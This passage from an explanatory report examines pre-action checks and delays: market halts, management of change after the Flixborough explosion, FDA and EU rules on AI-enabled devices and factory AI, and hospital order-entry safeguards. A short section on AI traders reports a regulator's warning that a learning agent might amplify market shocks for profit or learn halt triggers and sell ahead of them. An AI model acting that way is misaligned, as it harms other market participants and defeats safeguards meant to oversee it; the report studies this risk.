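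*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) gives a more favourable picture of halts, though for a narrower problem. It simulates a market with 1,000 simple traders and one stock worth 10,000, in which a share of the orders is turned into mistaken sales. Without effective controls, the price fell by about 2,050. A halt triggered by a price move of 100 within 10,000 time steps limited the average fall to 315, as did a price limit with the same settings. Over shorter windows the halt did better, because unfilled sell orders piled up at the edge of the price limit and hindered recovery. When the rule allowed a move of 1,000 in the same 10,000 steps, prices never fell fast enough to trigger it, and the full crash occurred.

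The simulated traders don't anticipate a halt, so this market can't produce a magnet effect. The mistaken orders also stop after a fixed period that keeps running during a halt, so less time remains for them when trading resumes. Some real errors do end by themselves, but Knight's router would have resumed sending orders after any halt unless somebody had used the time to disconnect it. Mizuta and Yagi prefer halts only for mistaken orders in individual stocks, where the magnet effect should matter least because few traders would see such a halt coming.

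### Longer hours and AI traders

In the United States, the longest remaining delay in share trading is the overnight close, which is shrinking as exchanges move towards nearly continuous weekday trading. This benefits overseas investors and anyone who wants to react to evening news at once. But the close has given firms time to install software, reconcile records and read error messages while there is little trading. Knight's 97 emails arrived in the last hour and a half of such a period. Knight wasted that time, but a better-run firm might have used it to prevent the whole loss. In a market that hardly closes, a faulty program can start doing damage as soon as it runs, and firms will have to make their riskier changes at the weekend or during a short daily break.

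The market-wide halt doesn't fit the new hours well either. As the MWCB Working Group described it in 2021, the system starts monitoring the index at 9:30 am, so a crash at 3 am would need another safeguard. Futures already have an overnight price limit. In March 2020, E-mini futures fell 5%, the overnight limit at the time, before three of the four market-wide halts. The Chicago exchange has since widened that limit to 7%.

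AI could also change who is trading during those hours. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed trading agents built on neural networks, which learn their strategies from data instead of following programmed rules. He warned that such an agent might learn to amplify a shock because doing so was profitable, and wanted firms to test these agents thoroughly and set tight limits on their risk and losses. Such an agent might also learn what triggers a halt and sell before it happens, like the investors in Chen's model. A limit on the size of the agent's positions would be harder to exploit in this way, because reaching it stops only that agent's trading and gives nobody else a reason to rush to trade.

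## Approval before a change in factories and chemical plants

Chemical companies rely heavily on checks they make before a plant starts up, because an explosion can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel an absurd trade a few hours later. One of these checks is *management of change*, a procedure in which someone describes a proposed alteration to the plant, works out what could go wrong, and gets approval before making it. Drug manufacturers usually call it "change control". Engineers often justify it with the story of a pipe at Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in eastern England.

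### The bypass at Flixborough

Nypro's works at Flixborough made a raw material for nylon. One section passed cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and under pressure. According to the official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), staff found the fifth reactor leaking on the evening of 27 March 1974, and the next morning they saw a crack in it about six feet long.

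Managers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth reactor to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. They treated the pipe as a routine plumbing job. At the meeting, only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting without knowing why the reactor had cracked. The court of inquiry thought that this worry, and the difficult job of lifting the reactor out, distracted him from the pipe.

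The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. The openings were also at different heights, which nobody at the meeting noticed, so the pipe needed bends. It sat between two flexible bellows, and at working pressure the liquid pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, which tended to buckle the pipe at its joints. Nypro's engineers had checked that a straight pipe of that width would withstand the pressure, but they did no calculations for a bent one. Their only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The bellows manufacturer's guide explained, with diagrams, that two bellows must not be out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has proper support, but nobody looked at it. Workers finished the pipe on the evening of 29 March, the day after the meeting.

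They tested the installed bypass for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre, slightly above the working pressure of 8.8. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes later calculations showing that the bellows would probably distort and fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar (a bar is about one kilogram per square centimetre). The plant's safety valves opened only at 11, so the bypass could pass its leak test and still burst before they opened.

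The plant ran for almost two months without obvious trouble. On Saturday 1 June the bypass gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Many more people would have been on the site on an ordinary working day.

The court considered what would have happened if the managers had waited to inspect the other reactors and find the cause of the crack. Skipping that inspection didn't directly cause the disaster, but doing it would have kept the plant shut for several days, so the bypass would not have been built in a rush. The court believed, "although we cannot be certain", that somebody would then have recognised at least some of the problems. For the bypass, the delay would have been incidental, since its purpose was to examine the reactors.

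A few days may not have been enough. The site had no works engineer, and nobody there had the mechanical training and authority to insist on a proper design. An outside engineer, J. F. Hughes, was available for advice and told the inquiry that he would have insisted on inspecting the reactors first. Extra days would have helped mainly if someone had used them to call Hughes or read the bellows guide. The bypass was then in service for almost two months, much longer than the delay the court had in mind. Nobody caught the error during that time because nobody had a reason to re-examine a pipe that seemed to work.

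The crack came from an earlier change that nobody had thought through. Workers had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the reactor (Mundy, 2024, *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster*). The water contained nitrates, which corroded the steel until it cracked.

The court recommended that companies design, build and test modifications to the same standards as the original plant. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), management of change became the most widely recognised result of the Flixborough disaster. The case for this practice is strong because other explanations of the disaster don't fit well. The court found that the original plant was well designed and that Nypro took safety seriously, and it found no evidence that the company put production first. Although the answer was in a manufacturer's brochure, conscientious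 people in a hurry failed to see that they had a design problem.

### A change request under the US rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 1992) made management of change a legal duty for plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The current text is in *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Before any change to a process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to address five points. The table applies them to the Flixborough bypass, which was installed 18 years before the rule.

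| Point to address | What Nypro would have had to work out |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why a bent 20-inch pipe between two bellows would hold, with calculations for that shape |
| Effect on safety and health | What would happen if the pipe or bellows failed with hot cyclohexane inside |
| Operating procedures | Whether five reactors needed different pressure limits or start-up steps |
| Time period | How long the bypass would stay, and what would replace it |
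| Authorisation | Who had to approve it, ideally a mechanical engineer |

The employer must then tell everyone whose work the change affects, and train them before the process restarts. The employer must also update any of the plant's safety information that the change makes out of date, such as its piping diagrams or its safe limits for temperature and pressure.

A larger modification also needs a safety review before start-up. The employer cannot put any of the hazardous chemical into the process until it has confirmed that the construction matches the design specification, adequate operating and emergency procedures are in place, the management of change requirements have been met, and the operators have finished their training. Nypro would have failed the first check, because it had only a chalk drawing to compare the pipe with.

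The rule requires approval but sets no minimum wait, so a company could complete the whole procedure in an afternoon. The employer also decides who approves a change. No government official has to agree, and the approver may be the manager who wants the plant running again. The Flixborough court wanted a stricter rule for pressure systems, requiring someone the authorities recognised as competent to inspect and test them after any significant modification.

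### How changes slip past the review

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which the eCFR defines as one that "satisfies the design specification". Some exemption is necessary because a hazard review for every worn bolt would be impractical. But the exemption is safe only if the specification covers every property that matters to safety. If a specification gives a gasket's size and pressure rating but not its material, a buyer could order a cheaper gasket made of a rubber that slowly dissolves in the product. The new gasket would still count as a replacement in kind, and nobody would know to write a change request.

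Temporary changes have no such exemption. People sometimes skip approval for them because they feel that something due to come out in a few weeks isn't worth the paperwork, but a temporary pipe holds the same pressure as a permanent one. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, marked Flixborough's thirtieth anniversary with a bulletin for factory staff. CCPS's *Flixborough* (2004) told them to evaluate every change, "even Temporary ones". The rule's "time period" should also stop a temporary change from becoming permanent unnoticed, but only if someone is responsible for removing it or renewing the approval when the time runs out.

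A single wrong judgement can also remove both checks. A modified plant needs a safety review before start-up only when the change is big enough to alter the plant's safety information. A supervisor who thinks a new pipe is routine plumbing will probably not write a change request or see a need for a start-up review. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes in these two slices are likely to line up, because the same mistake makes both.

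Small changes can also be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone, and the person reviewing the latest one might not know about the others. The rule deals with this by requiring a team to update the plant's whole hazard analysis at least every five years and check that it still matches the process. The team must include someone with experience of that process. The team may well find a dangerous combination, but possibly years after the plant began running with it.

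### Graded waits in drug manufacturing

For US drug manufacturers, the reviewer is an outside body, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its current system dates from *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004), a rule that implemented a 1997 law. The wait depends on how likely a change is to harm the drug's quality. The table summarises the current text, from the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application).

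| Potential for harm | When the firm may sell drugs made with the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | After the FDA approves it | A different sterilisation method |
| Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless it objects | A new container seal that doesn't affect quality |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has designated | As soon as the FDA receives notice | An extra quality test |
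| Minimal | At once, with a report in the next annual report | A replacement machine of the same design |

The 30-day wait is a hold, so the firm can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond. This protects the firm from a slow reviewer, but the wait won't catch a problem if the FDA hasn't read the notice. Within the 30 days, the FDA can tell the firm that information is missing or that the change needs full approval. If the FDA later disapproves the change, it can order the firm to stop distributing the drug. The firm must assess the effects of manufacturing changes of every grade before it sells the product.

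These waits restrict distribution, not production. A firm can make batches with the new process while it waits, at the risk of being unable to sell them. The drug can't hurt patients while it is in the warehouse, so the FDA can check the change quite late, and the firm loses less time. At a chemical plant, the check has to come before the new process starts, because the process is dangerous from that moment.

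The third row of the table covers changes that mostly make a drug safer. A firm can strengthen a warning on a label as soon as the FDA receives the notice. The new warning could be mistaken, but the FDA evidently considers it riskier to leave patients with the old one for another month.

As with replacements in kind, the firm is the first to classify the change. If it wrongly calls a moderate change minor, the FDA may not learn of it until the annual report, many months after patients have started taking the drug. Under the FDA's rules, though, even a like-for-like replacement of a machine leaves a record that someone could check after a run of bad batches, whereas the OSHA rule doesn't require a change request for one.

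### Approving a range of changes in advance

A firm that expects to make the same kind of change repeatedly can ask the FDA to approve a protocol for it. The protocol describes the type of change, the tests the firm will run and the results that count as a pass. Once the FDA approves the protocol, the firm may be able to report each such change in a less strict reporting category.

For example, a firm might sell a tablet with a shelf life of two years and believe that it keeps for three. Under an approved protocol, it would store production batches for three years and test them. If they passed, it could print the later expiry date and tell the FDA in its next annual report. The FDA wouldn't need to review the new date because it had already reviewed the test.

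ICH Q12, a guideline from the body that coordinates drug rules between countries, promotes such protocols internationally. It also encourages firms and regulators to agree on which features of a manufacturing process are important enough that firms must report any change to them.

Under the ordinary procedure, the FDA reviews a particular change and its results. When it approves a protocol in advance, it has no results and must judge whether the proposed tests would reveal a problem. This is harder in one way, since the reviewer has to imagine what could go wrong. But the FDA and the firm agree on the pass mark before either knows whether the change meets it. This helps because a firm that has already refitted a factory has a strong incentive to argue that a slightly worse result is good enough.

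The FDA has applied the same idea to medical devices that use AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a later change generally requires another submission. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain on new data. In 2019 the FDA proposed a *predetermined change control plan*, which a manufacturer submits with the device to describe the changes it intends to make later. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* that the plan should list the modifications, give the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact.

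For example, the maker of a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays may know that hospitals will buy new scanners and that the program will need retraining on their images. The maker could state in the plan how many images it will collect from each new scanner, what share of known pneumonia cases the retrained program must detect, and that the old version will stay in use if the new one falls short. It could then update the program without another submission, perhaps releasing the new version to a few hospitals first, as in a staged release of ordinary software. If it wanted the program to detect tumours as well, it would have to go back to the FDA.

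RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that most makers of AI-enabled devices from 2023 to 2025 weren't using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and called this a "missed opportunity". This may be partly because the FDA issued its guidance only in December 2024 and, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), published the final version in August 2025. A plan also takes effort at the start and is little use to a firm that can't predict its changes. A count of plans can't show whether the devices without one missed useful updates or didn't need any.

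### When software keeps adjusting the process

Factories have long used automatic adjustment. At Flixborough, a valve could hold the cyclohexane at a set temperature by letting in more or less steam, and it would have been absurd to write a change request each time the valve moved. Engineers approve the rule the controller follows and the limits it works within. A program that adjusts one setting every ten seconds makes 8,640 adjustments a day, which is too many for people to approve individually.

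Setting a limit on each quantity works well for a simple controller that holds one quantity steady. It is less reliable for software that looks for the best combination of several quantities, because the combination can be dangerous even when each quantity is within its limit. Suppose engineers have set a maximum temperature and a maximum amount of catalyst for a reactor, after testing each with the other at its usual level. Operators have always stayed near the middle of both ranges. An optimising program finds that the yield is highest when both are just below their maximum, and runs the reactor there all day. It hasn't broken any limit, but nobody has tested the reactor under those conditions. The operators' habit of staying well within the limits was a safety margin, and the plant probably never recorded it as one.

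A program that learns while it runs creates a further difficulty, because its rule for choosing settings also changes. If engineers approve the program on Monday, it may behave differently by Friday even if nobody has edited it. They could freeze it and retest each new version before use, which gives up some of the benefit of learning. Or they could let it learn within fixed limits that it cannot change, an approach that a later section develops for AI-run processes.

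### The EU's draft rules on AI in drug factories

In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, published a draft called *Annex 22* for consultation. It would add rules on AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice. For "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would allow only models that are static, meaning they don't learn during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. It would limit large language models to non-critical work, with a qualified person responsible for checking that their output is suitable.

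A manufacturer would have to put the model, the system around it and the whole process under change control before using the model. After any change to these, it would have to consider whether to test the model again, and justify a decision not to. Changes to the physical objects that the model examines would count too. If a camera inspects vials, a new type of vial would be a change even if the software stayed the same. The draft also asks for regular monitoring, because conditions can drift without anyone deciding to change them, for example when the lighting deteriorates.

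The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm has to know how well the old process performed. This comes closer than the US rules to making firms count what automation removes, but how well it works depends on how completely the firm lists what the old process caught. Suppose a program replaces an inspector whose job was to find cracked vials but who also noticed crooked labels. If the firm measured only how many cracked vials the inspector found, the program could pass even though nobody was checking the labels any more.

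Where a person makes the final decision with a model's help, the draft lets the firm test the model less. In exchange, the firm must monitor the person's performance as it would any other manual process, and in some cases the person must check every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case where human approval missed a model's errors. A client used an AI tool to rate how serious each manufacturing problem was, and a quality team approved every rating. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, but Bhandari's review compared a few months of them and found that one site's problems were always rated medium or low, when some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile", which seldom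 came up at this site because it did packaging.

This is one anecdote from someone who sells compliance advice, but the mechanism is plausible. A longer wait before each approval wouldn't have helped the quality team, because no single rating revealed the error. How soon anyone noticed it depended on how often somebody compared many ratings.

As of November 2026, Annex 22 is still a draft. It received about 1,300 comments. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) expected the final version by the end of the year, but by June publication had slipped to early 2027 (EMA, *Final Minutes*, 2026).

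The main dispute is over the ban on adaptive and generative models in critical uses. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many commenters wanted regulators to judge each use by its risk instead of prohibiting a whole technology. They have a point, since a deterministic model can make the same mistake every time. The restriction mainly makes testing more informative, because a static, deterministic model in the factory is the same one that passed the tests. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 where the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how safeguards could stay effective as a model changes, and whether some critical decisions should stay off limits whatever the safeguards.

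### Evidence that change control works

Most of the evidence comes from accidents. IChemE lists poor management of change as an underlying cause of many accidents since Flixborough, including the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea 14 years later. The exact pipe fault at Flixborough may not have recurred, and the court there thought such a combination of errors "very unlikely ever to be repeated". The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, has also blamed poor change control in several of its cases.

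These investigations show clearly how an error got through. At Flixborough, the missing information had been published and an ordinary engineer could have done the calculations, so a competent review would probably have stopped the bypass. But the investigations can't show how much change control reduces the number of accidents, because they cover only the changes that went wrong.

Suppose investigators find that a poor review preceded eight of every ten accidents that follow a change. If 80% of all changes get a poor review, they would find this even if reviews made no difference. If only 20% do, a poorly reviewed change is 16 times as likely to end in an accident as a well-reviewed one. Accident reports don't give the share of ordinary changes that get a poor review, so they can't distinguish these cases. Even a 16-fold difference might not be due to reviews alone, since companies that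 skimp on reviews may also skimp on maintenance.

Hindsight adds to the problem, because most accidents follow a change of some kind, and investigators who know which pipe burst can easily describe a review that would have caught the fault. The change requests would provide better evidence. A company could count how many its reviewers rejected or altered, and ask engineers who didn't know the outcome how many of the original proposals were dangerous. That would give a rough catch rate, though it would leave out changes that nobody submitted.

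### The cost of waiting for approval

Manufacturers complain that slow approval stops them from making improvements they already know about. If a firm develops a better sterilisation method, it has to keep selling drugs made with the old one until the FDA approves the change. The FDA partly allows for this by letting firms ask for a faster review on public health grounds. A firm may also decide that a modest improvement isn't worth a submission and keep the old process for years. Nobody records the harm from that decision or the errors that people catch during incidental delays, so a fair assessment of a wait would have to estimate both.

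Approval in advance works well for changes that a firm can foresee. The firm still has to run the tests, but it no longer waits for a reviewer to read the results, and reviewers have more time for unusual changes. Someone still needs to review unforeseen changes before they go ahead. Approval in advance would not have covered the Flixborough bypass, because nobody would have written a protocol for replacing a cracked reactor with a bent pipe.

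It also depends on the firm noticing when it has left the approved range. Bhandari's client had extended its tool to the packaging site without anyone treating this as a change. The client now requires a formal change request before it uses the tool at a site the tool hasn't learned from.

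## Electronic drug orders in hospitals and the checks around them

A large hospital group handles tens of thousands of orders a day for drugs, scans and tests, while a chemical plant may review a few changes a week. The hospital group's computers record when staff place or cancel an order, so researchers can measure which mistakes people catch between decision and effect, and how fast, much better than they can in factories or stock markets.

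A paper drug order usually passed through four people. A doctor wrote it in the patient's chart, a clerk copied it out for the pharmacy and the ward, a pharmacist reviewed it and sent up the drug, and a nurse gave it. The clerk could misread the handwriting, but could also ring the doctor about a dose that looked odd. While the order was in transit, the doctor had time to remember, for example, that the patient was allergic to penicillin.

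With electronic ordering, the doctor types the order and the pharmacist and nurse can see it at once. This removes the clerk and the travelling paper but keeps the pharmacist and the nurse. The best-known early study, by David Bates and colleagues (1998), found fewer serious medication errors after a Boston hospital made the change. Ross Koppel and colleagues (2005) then described new errors that the software made easier. For example, a screen listed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and doctors mistook these for the usual doses.

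*An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry System* shows that some errors became less common and others more common after one orthopaedic ward adopted electronic ordering. An observer watched nurses give drugs before and after the change, and the share of doses with an error fell from 17.1% to 14.1%. Drugs that nobody had ordered fell from 5.0% of doses to 1.8%, but drugs given at the wrong time rose from 0.7% to 2.0%. Hospitals probably lost little by no longer having clerks copy orders, because copying itself caused many errors.

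### How quickly people notice a wrong order

Researchers have focused most on orders that doctors place for the wrong patient. In the Joint Commission's *One catastrophic error led to a career* (2023), Jason Adelman, a patient safety researcher at Columbia University, traces this work to a dose of methadone that went to the wrong person. Hospitals relied on staff to report such mistakes, but staff reported very few. Adelman's team instead searched the ordering records for what they called "retract-and-reorder" events, in which a doctor places an order, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten.

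*Diagnostic Error Measures* (Adelman, 2016) reports 6,885 such events in a year at a New York hospital group. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (2013), Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues asked doctors about 223 events and found that 170 (76%) were real mistakes. That implies 5,246 wrong-patient orders in the year, or about 14 a day. One clinician in six placed at least one, according to *Measure Worksheet 2723*, an assessment by the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of healthcare quality.

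Doctors cancel many more orders for other reasons than for having chosen the wrong patient. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, examined 21.4 million orders from one year at a large health system. Clinicians cancelled 385,965 of these, or 1.8%, within half an hour. About 3% of the cancellations fitted the wrong-patient pattern. Much more often, the doctor reordered for the same patient with a different dose, frequency or route.

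A doctor may cancel an order quickly because a test result has just arrived, not because the order was a mistake. Adelman (2022) reported in *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures* that when researchers phoned doctors soon after quick cancellations, about 76% of the canceled orders proved to be errors. At that rate, over the whole year, clinicians caught roughly 290,000 errors within half an hour, or 800 a day. The estimate is rough because the researchers interviewed a convenience sample of doctors. If every order took effect the moment a doctor signed it, nobody could catch these errors in time.

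Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, review 15 studies of this kind. In one of them, the median time between placing a drug order and cancelling it as a mistake was 0.38 hours, or about 23 minutes. If the chance of noticing stays constant, as in the earlier formula, a median of 23 minutes means an average time to notice, τ, of about 33 minutes. The formula then gives these results:

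| Delay before the order takes effect | Share of noticeable errors caught |
|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 0.1% |
| 10 minutes | 26% |
| 30 minutes | 60% |
| 1 hour | 84% |
| 2 hours | 97% |

These figures cover only errors that somebody eventually cancelled, so they don't measure how many went unnoticed. They suggest that the first hour or two matters most, and that a hospital gains little by waiting another day unless somebody does a new check in that time.

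Doctors told researchers that they usually spotted their errors when they reread the order after signing it. Nurses noticed when an order didn't fit the patient's condition, or when a task they expected was missing from their list. The missing task is for the patient who should have had the order, and someone will notice its absence only if they expect the task and look for it. In another study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken drug orders.

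One clinician described relying on the pharmacist to catch errors in orders placed in a hurry. A good later check can make people less careful at the start. If a pharmacist catches 80% of errors but doctors make twice as many because they trust the pharmacist, the number that get through falls by only 60% rather than 80%.

*Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* gives an approximate catch rate for scans that use radiation at a large health system in 2019. Of 151 wrong-patient orders, staff caught 148 (98%), and three patients had a scan meant for somebody else. The true catch rate may be lower, because the three cases come from hospitals' reports to New York state, which would not include a scan that nobody recognised as a mistake. The rate may also be lower for drug orders, since a patient normally has to travel to the scanner and meet the staff who run it.

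### A click, a pause and retyping

Adelman and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of two small obstacles from December 2010 to June 2011. They divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups, who placed orders in 901,776 sessions. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports about 3.3 million orders. The task descriptions below come from Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

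| Group | Before ordering, the clinician had to | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Do nothing extra | – |
| Confirmation | See the patient's name, sex and age, and click once | 16% lower (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%) |
| Retyping | Type the patient's initials, sex and age | 40% lower (29% to 50%) |

Retyping worked better, probably because a person can click a button without reading the name above it. If the wrong record is open, the initials of the patient the doctor has in mind won't match it. In a later study of retyping, clinicians said they often realised they had the wrong patient before the software alerted them. Retyping also takes longer than clicking, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the added time and how much from closer attention.

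Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a pause in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, a window prompted the doctor to confirm the patient's identity and blocked further steps for 2.5 seconds. The rate of wrong-patient orders fell by 30% (from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch). Two years later it was still 24.8% below the original rate, so doctors hadn't simply learned to ignore the window.

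Green and colleagues compared the rate before and after, and used inpatients at the same time as a second comparison, but didn't randomise. Both comparisons showed the fall. Since the pause and the question appeared together, this study can't separate their effects either. But by the formula above, 2.5 seconds of ordinary waiting would catch about one noticeable error in a thousand, so the window must have worked mainly by making doctors look at the name before they had typed anything or had anything to undo.

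Doctors spent an average of 4.2 seconds on the window, which added about two minutes to a shift. Most sessions involve the right patient, so preventing one event took roughly 1,300 viewings, or 1.5 hours of doctors' time.

The true time spent per prevented error may be higher, because a retract-and-reorder event is by definition a mistake that the doctor corrected within minutes. One NQF reviewer objected to the measure for this reason, finding its link to errors that reach patients unclear. If doctors catch 49 wrong-patient orders for each one that gets through, as in the imaging study, and the pause reduces both in proportion, it takes about 74 hours of doctors' time to prevent one error that would have reached a patient. Many of these errors would do little harm, since only 21% of the retracted orders in Green's study were for drugs, according to The Hospitalist. A few could be fatal,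 and preventing one of those would be well worth 74 hours.

A hospital that watches only this count also can't tell whether a fall means that doctors made fewer mistakes or caught fewer. Adelman and Green treated a fall as success, which is reasonable for a check that comes before the order. Lambert (2022) tested prompts that asked doctors for a diagnosis when they ordered a drug with a confusable name, and hoped for a rise. The researchers predicted that doctors would cancel about a quarter more wrong-drug and wrong-patient orders, because the prompt would make them notice the mistake. Wrong-patient cancellations didn't change significantly.

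Some checks add no delay. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, studied a children's hospital group where only some patient records had a photograph. The odds of a wrong-patient event were 40% lower when there was a photograph, about the same reduction as with retyping. The study wasn't randomised, and patients with photographs may differ from others in ways that the statistical adjustment missed. But if the result holds, hospitals could get most of the benefit by improving the information on the screen, without slowing anyone down.

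Limiting doctors to one open patient record at a time may not prevent them from mixing up patients. Some hospitals considered this limit because many people suspected that open records caused the mix-ups, but Garrod and colleagues cite studies in which having several open made no difference. Interruptions seem to matter more, since one study attributed over 80% of wrong-patient orders to them. A clinician told researchers that colleagues see a doctor sitting at a computer as a chance to ask questions.

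### Warnings that people stop reading

Ordering software also warns about allergies, high doses and harmful drug interactions. In principle, these warnings replace some of the checking that the clerk and the waiting time used to provide, and they aren't affected by fatigue. But doctors in many hospitals override most of them, and clinicians in the studies above complained of "alert fatigue" from long and indirect messages.

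Doctors can have a high override rate without being careless. Suppose only five of 100 alerts matter. A perfect doctor would override 95, and a doctor who never reads them would override 100. The two rates are close, but the second doctor misses all five dangerous orders. A hospital learns more by checking a sample of the overridden orders, or by placing dangerous test orders for imaginary patients.

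Slides for *A National Web Conference on Assessing Safety Risks* report a test of the drug-ordering systems at 63 hospitals. The software detected only 53% of the orders that would have been fatal, yet it interrupted doctors about many harmless ones. Doctors who assume that an order is safe because it produced no alert would be worse off than doctors whose systems have no alerts.

In a notorious case of people continuing past a warning, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left these off the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20's software had one of the same faults, but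 nobody had noticed it because the interlocks kept it from hurting anyone.

The manufacturer had also let operators copy each setting by pressing the return key, after they complained that it took too long to set up the treatment in the room and then enter the same settings again at a console outside. In Texas in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake, noticed, and changed the setting to electrons within a few seconds. The software missed the correction because it was still positioning the machine's magnets, so a slower operator would not have triggered the fault.

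The machine then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual didn't explain, along with a reading that suggested too small a dose. These machines often paused for trivial reasons, and operators could resume by pressing a single key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose. The operator had the time and authority to stop during the pause, but the reading was wrong, and months of false alarms had made resuming a habit. Approval prompts for AI agents can create the same habit.

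### A second nurse

Many hospitals require two nurses to check the patient, drug and dose before giving the riskiest drugs. This helps more when the second nurse checks independently. In a simulation called *Opioid Room of Horrors*, 60% of hospital staff noticed that the name on a patient's wristband didn't match the record. If a second person had the same chance of noticing and worked alone, the pair would catch 84% of such errors. If the first nurse reads out the details and the second just agrees, the pair would still catch only about 60%.

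Staff often don't do the check properly. Participants in that simulation completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check, and fewer than half checked the dose. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of studies on real wards, found that nurses follow the procedure inconsistently because they are interrupted, can't find a colleague, or think the drug isn't dangerous enough to need it. According to the review, a signature for a completed check also doesn't show that the second nurse thought independently.

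Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give drugs in a children's hospital and found that independent checks were rare. Where the rules required a double check, they found no clear link between doing one and making fewer errors. An earlier systematic review, which *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* summarises, also found too little evidence to say that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review hadn't recorded whether the second check was independent, so they may have tested checks that were only a formality. A hospital that wants the benefit of a second check would have to keep the second nurse from seeing the first one's answer, and give both of them time.

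### When the delay does the harm

In a children's hospital, waiting for a drug can be more dangerous than getting a slightly wrong one. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) is a study of children whom other hospitals had transferred to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for specialist care. The hospital had installed electronic ordering over six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005).

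In the 13 months before the change, 2.8% of 1,394 transferred children died. In the five months after it, 6.6% of 548 died. That was 36 children, compared with about 15 at the earlier rate. After adjusting for other differences between the two groups, the researchers still found that the odds of death had more than tripled.

*Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) gives two likely reasons for the increase in deaths. Doctors spent longer entering orders, which left less time for patients. The hospital had also moved its drugs from the bedside to the central pharmacy, so they took longer to arrive. The software got the doctor's decision to the pharmacist sooner, but the time from decision to dose got longer. For a child in shock, that delay could do more harm than any error the software caught.

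The move to a central pharmacy wasn't part of the software. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) therefore objected, in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, that the study attributed to electronic ordering the effects of changes in policy and working practice that the hospital had made at the same time. This seems right, but the deaths are still worrying because a hospital that buys such a system nearly always changes its routines too. The study is also weaker evidence than the trial of retyping because it covers one hospital, has no comparison group, and compares five months with the previous 13, which had a different mix of seasons.

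Five years later, Stanford's children's hospital reported the opposite. *Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate* (Longhurst and colleagues, 2010) compared death rates before and after the hospital adopted electronic ordering in 2007, and found a 20% drop over 18 months. California Healthline's *CPOE Leads to Drop in Patient Mortality, California Study Finds* gives this as two fewer deaths per 1,000 discharges, or 36 fewer in all. The study covered nearly 100,000 discharges since 2001.

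Part of the fall in deaths may have had other causes. In 2005, Stanford had introduced rapid response teams, which hurry to patients who are getting worse. Deaths had already dropped once after that, according to *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Friedman (2010) reported for Stanford that the researchers acknowledged other patient care initiatives may have contributed.

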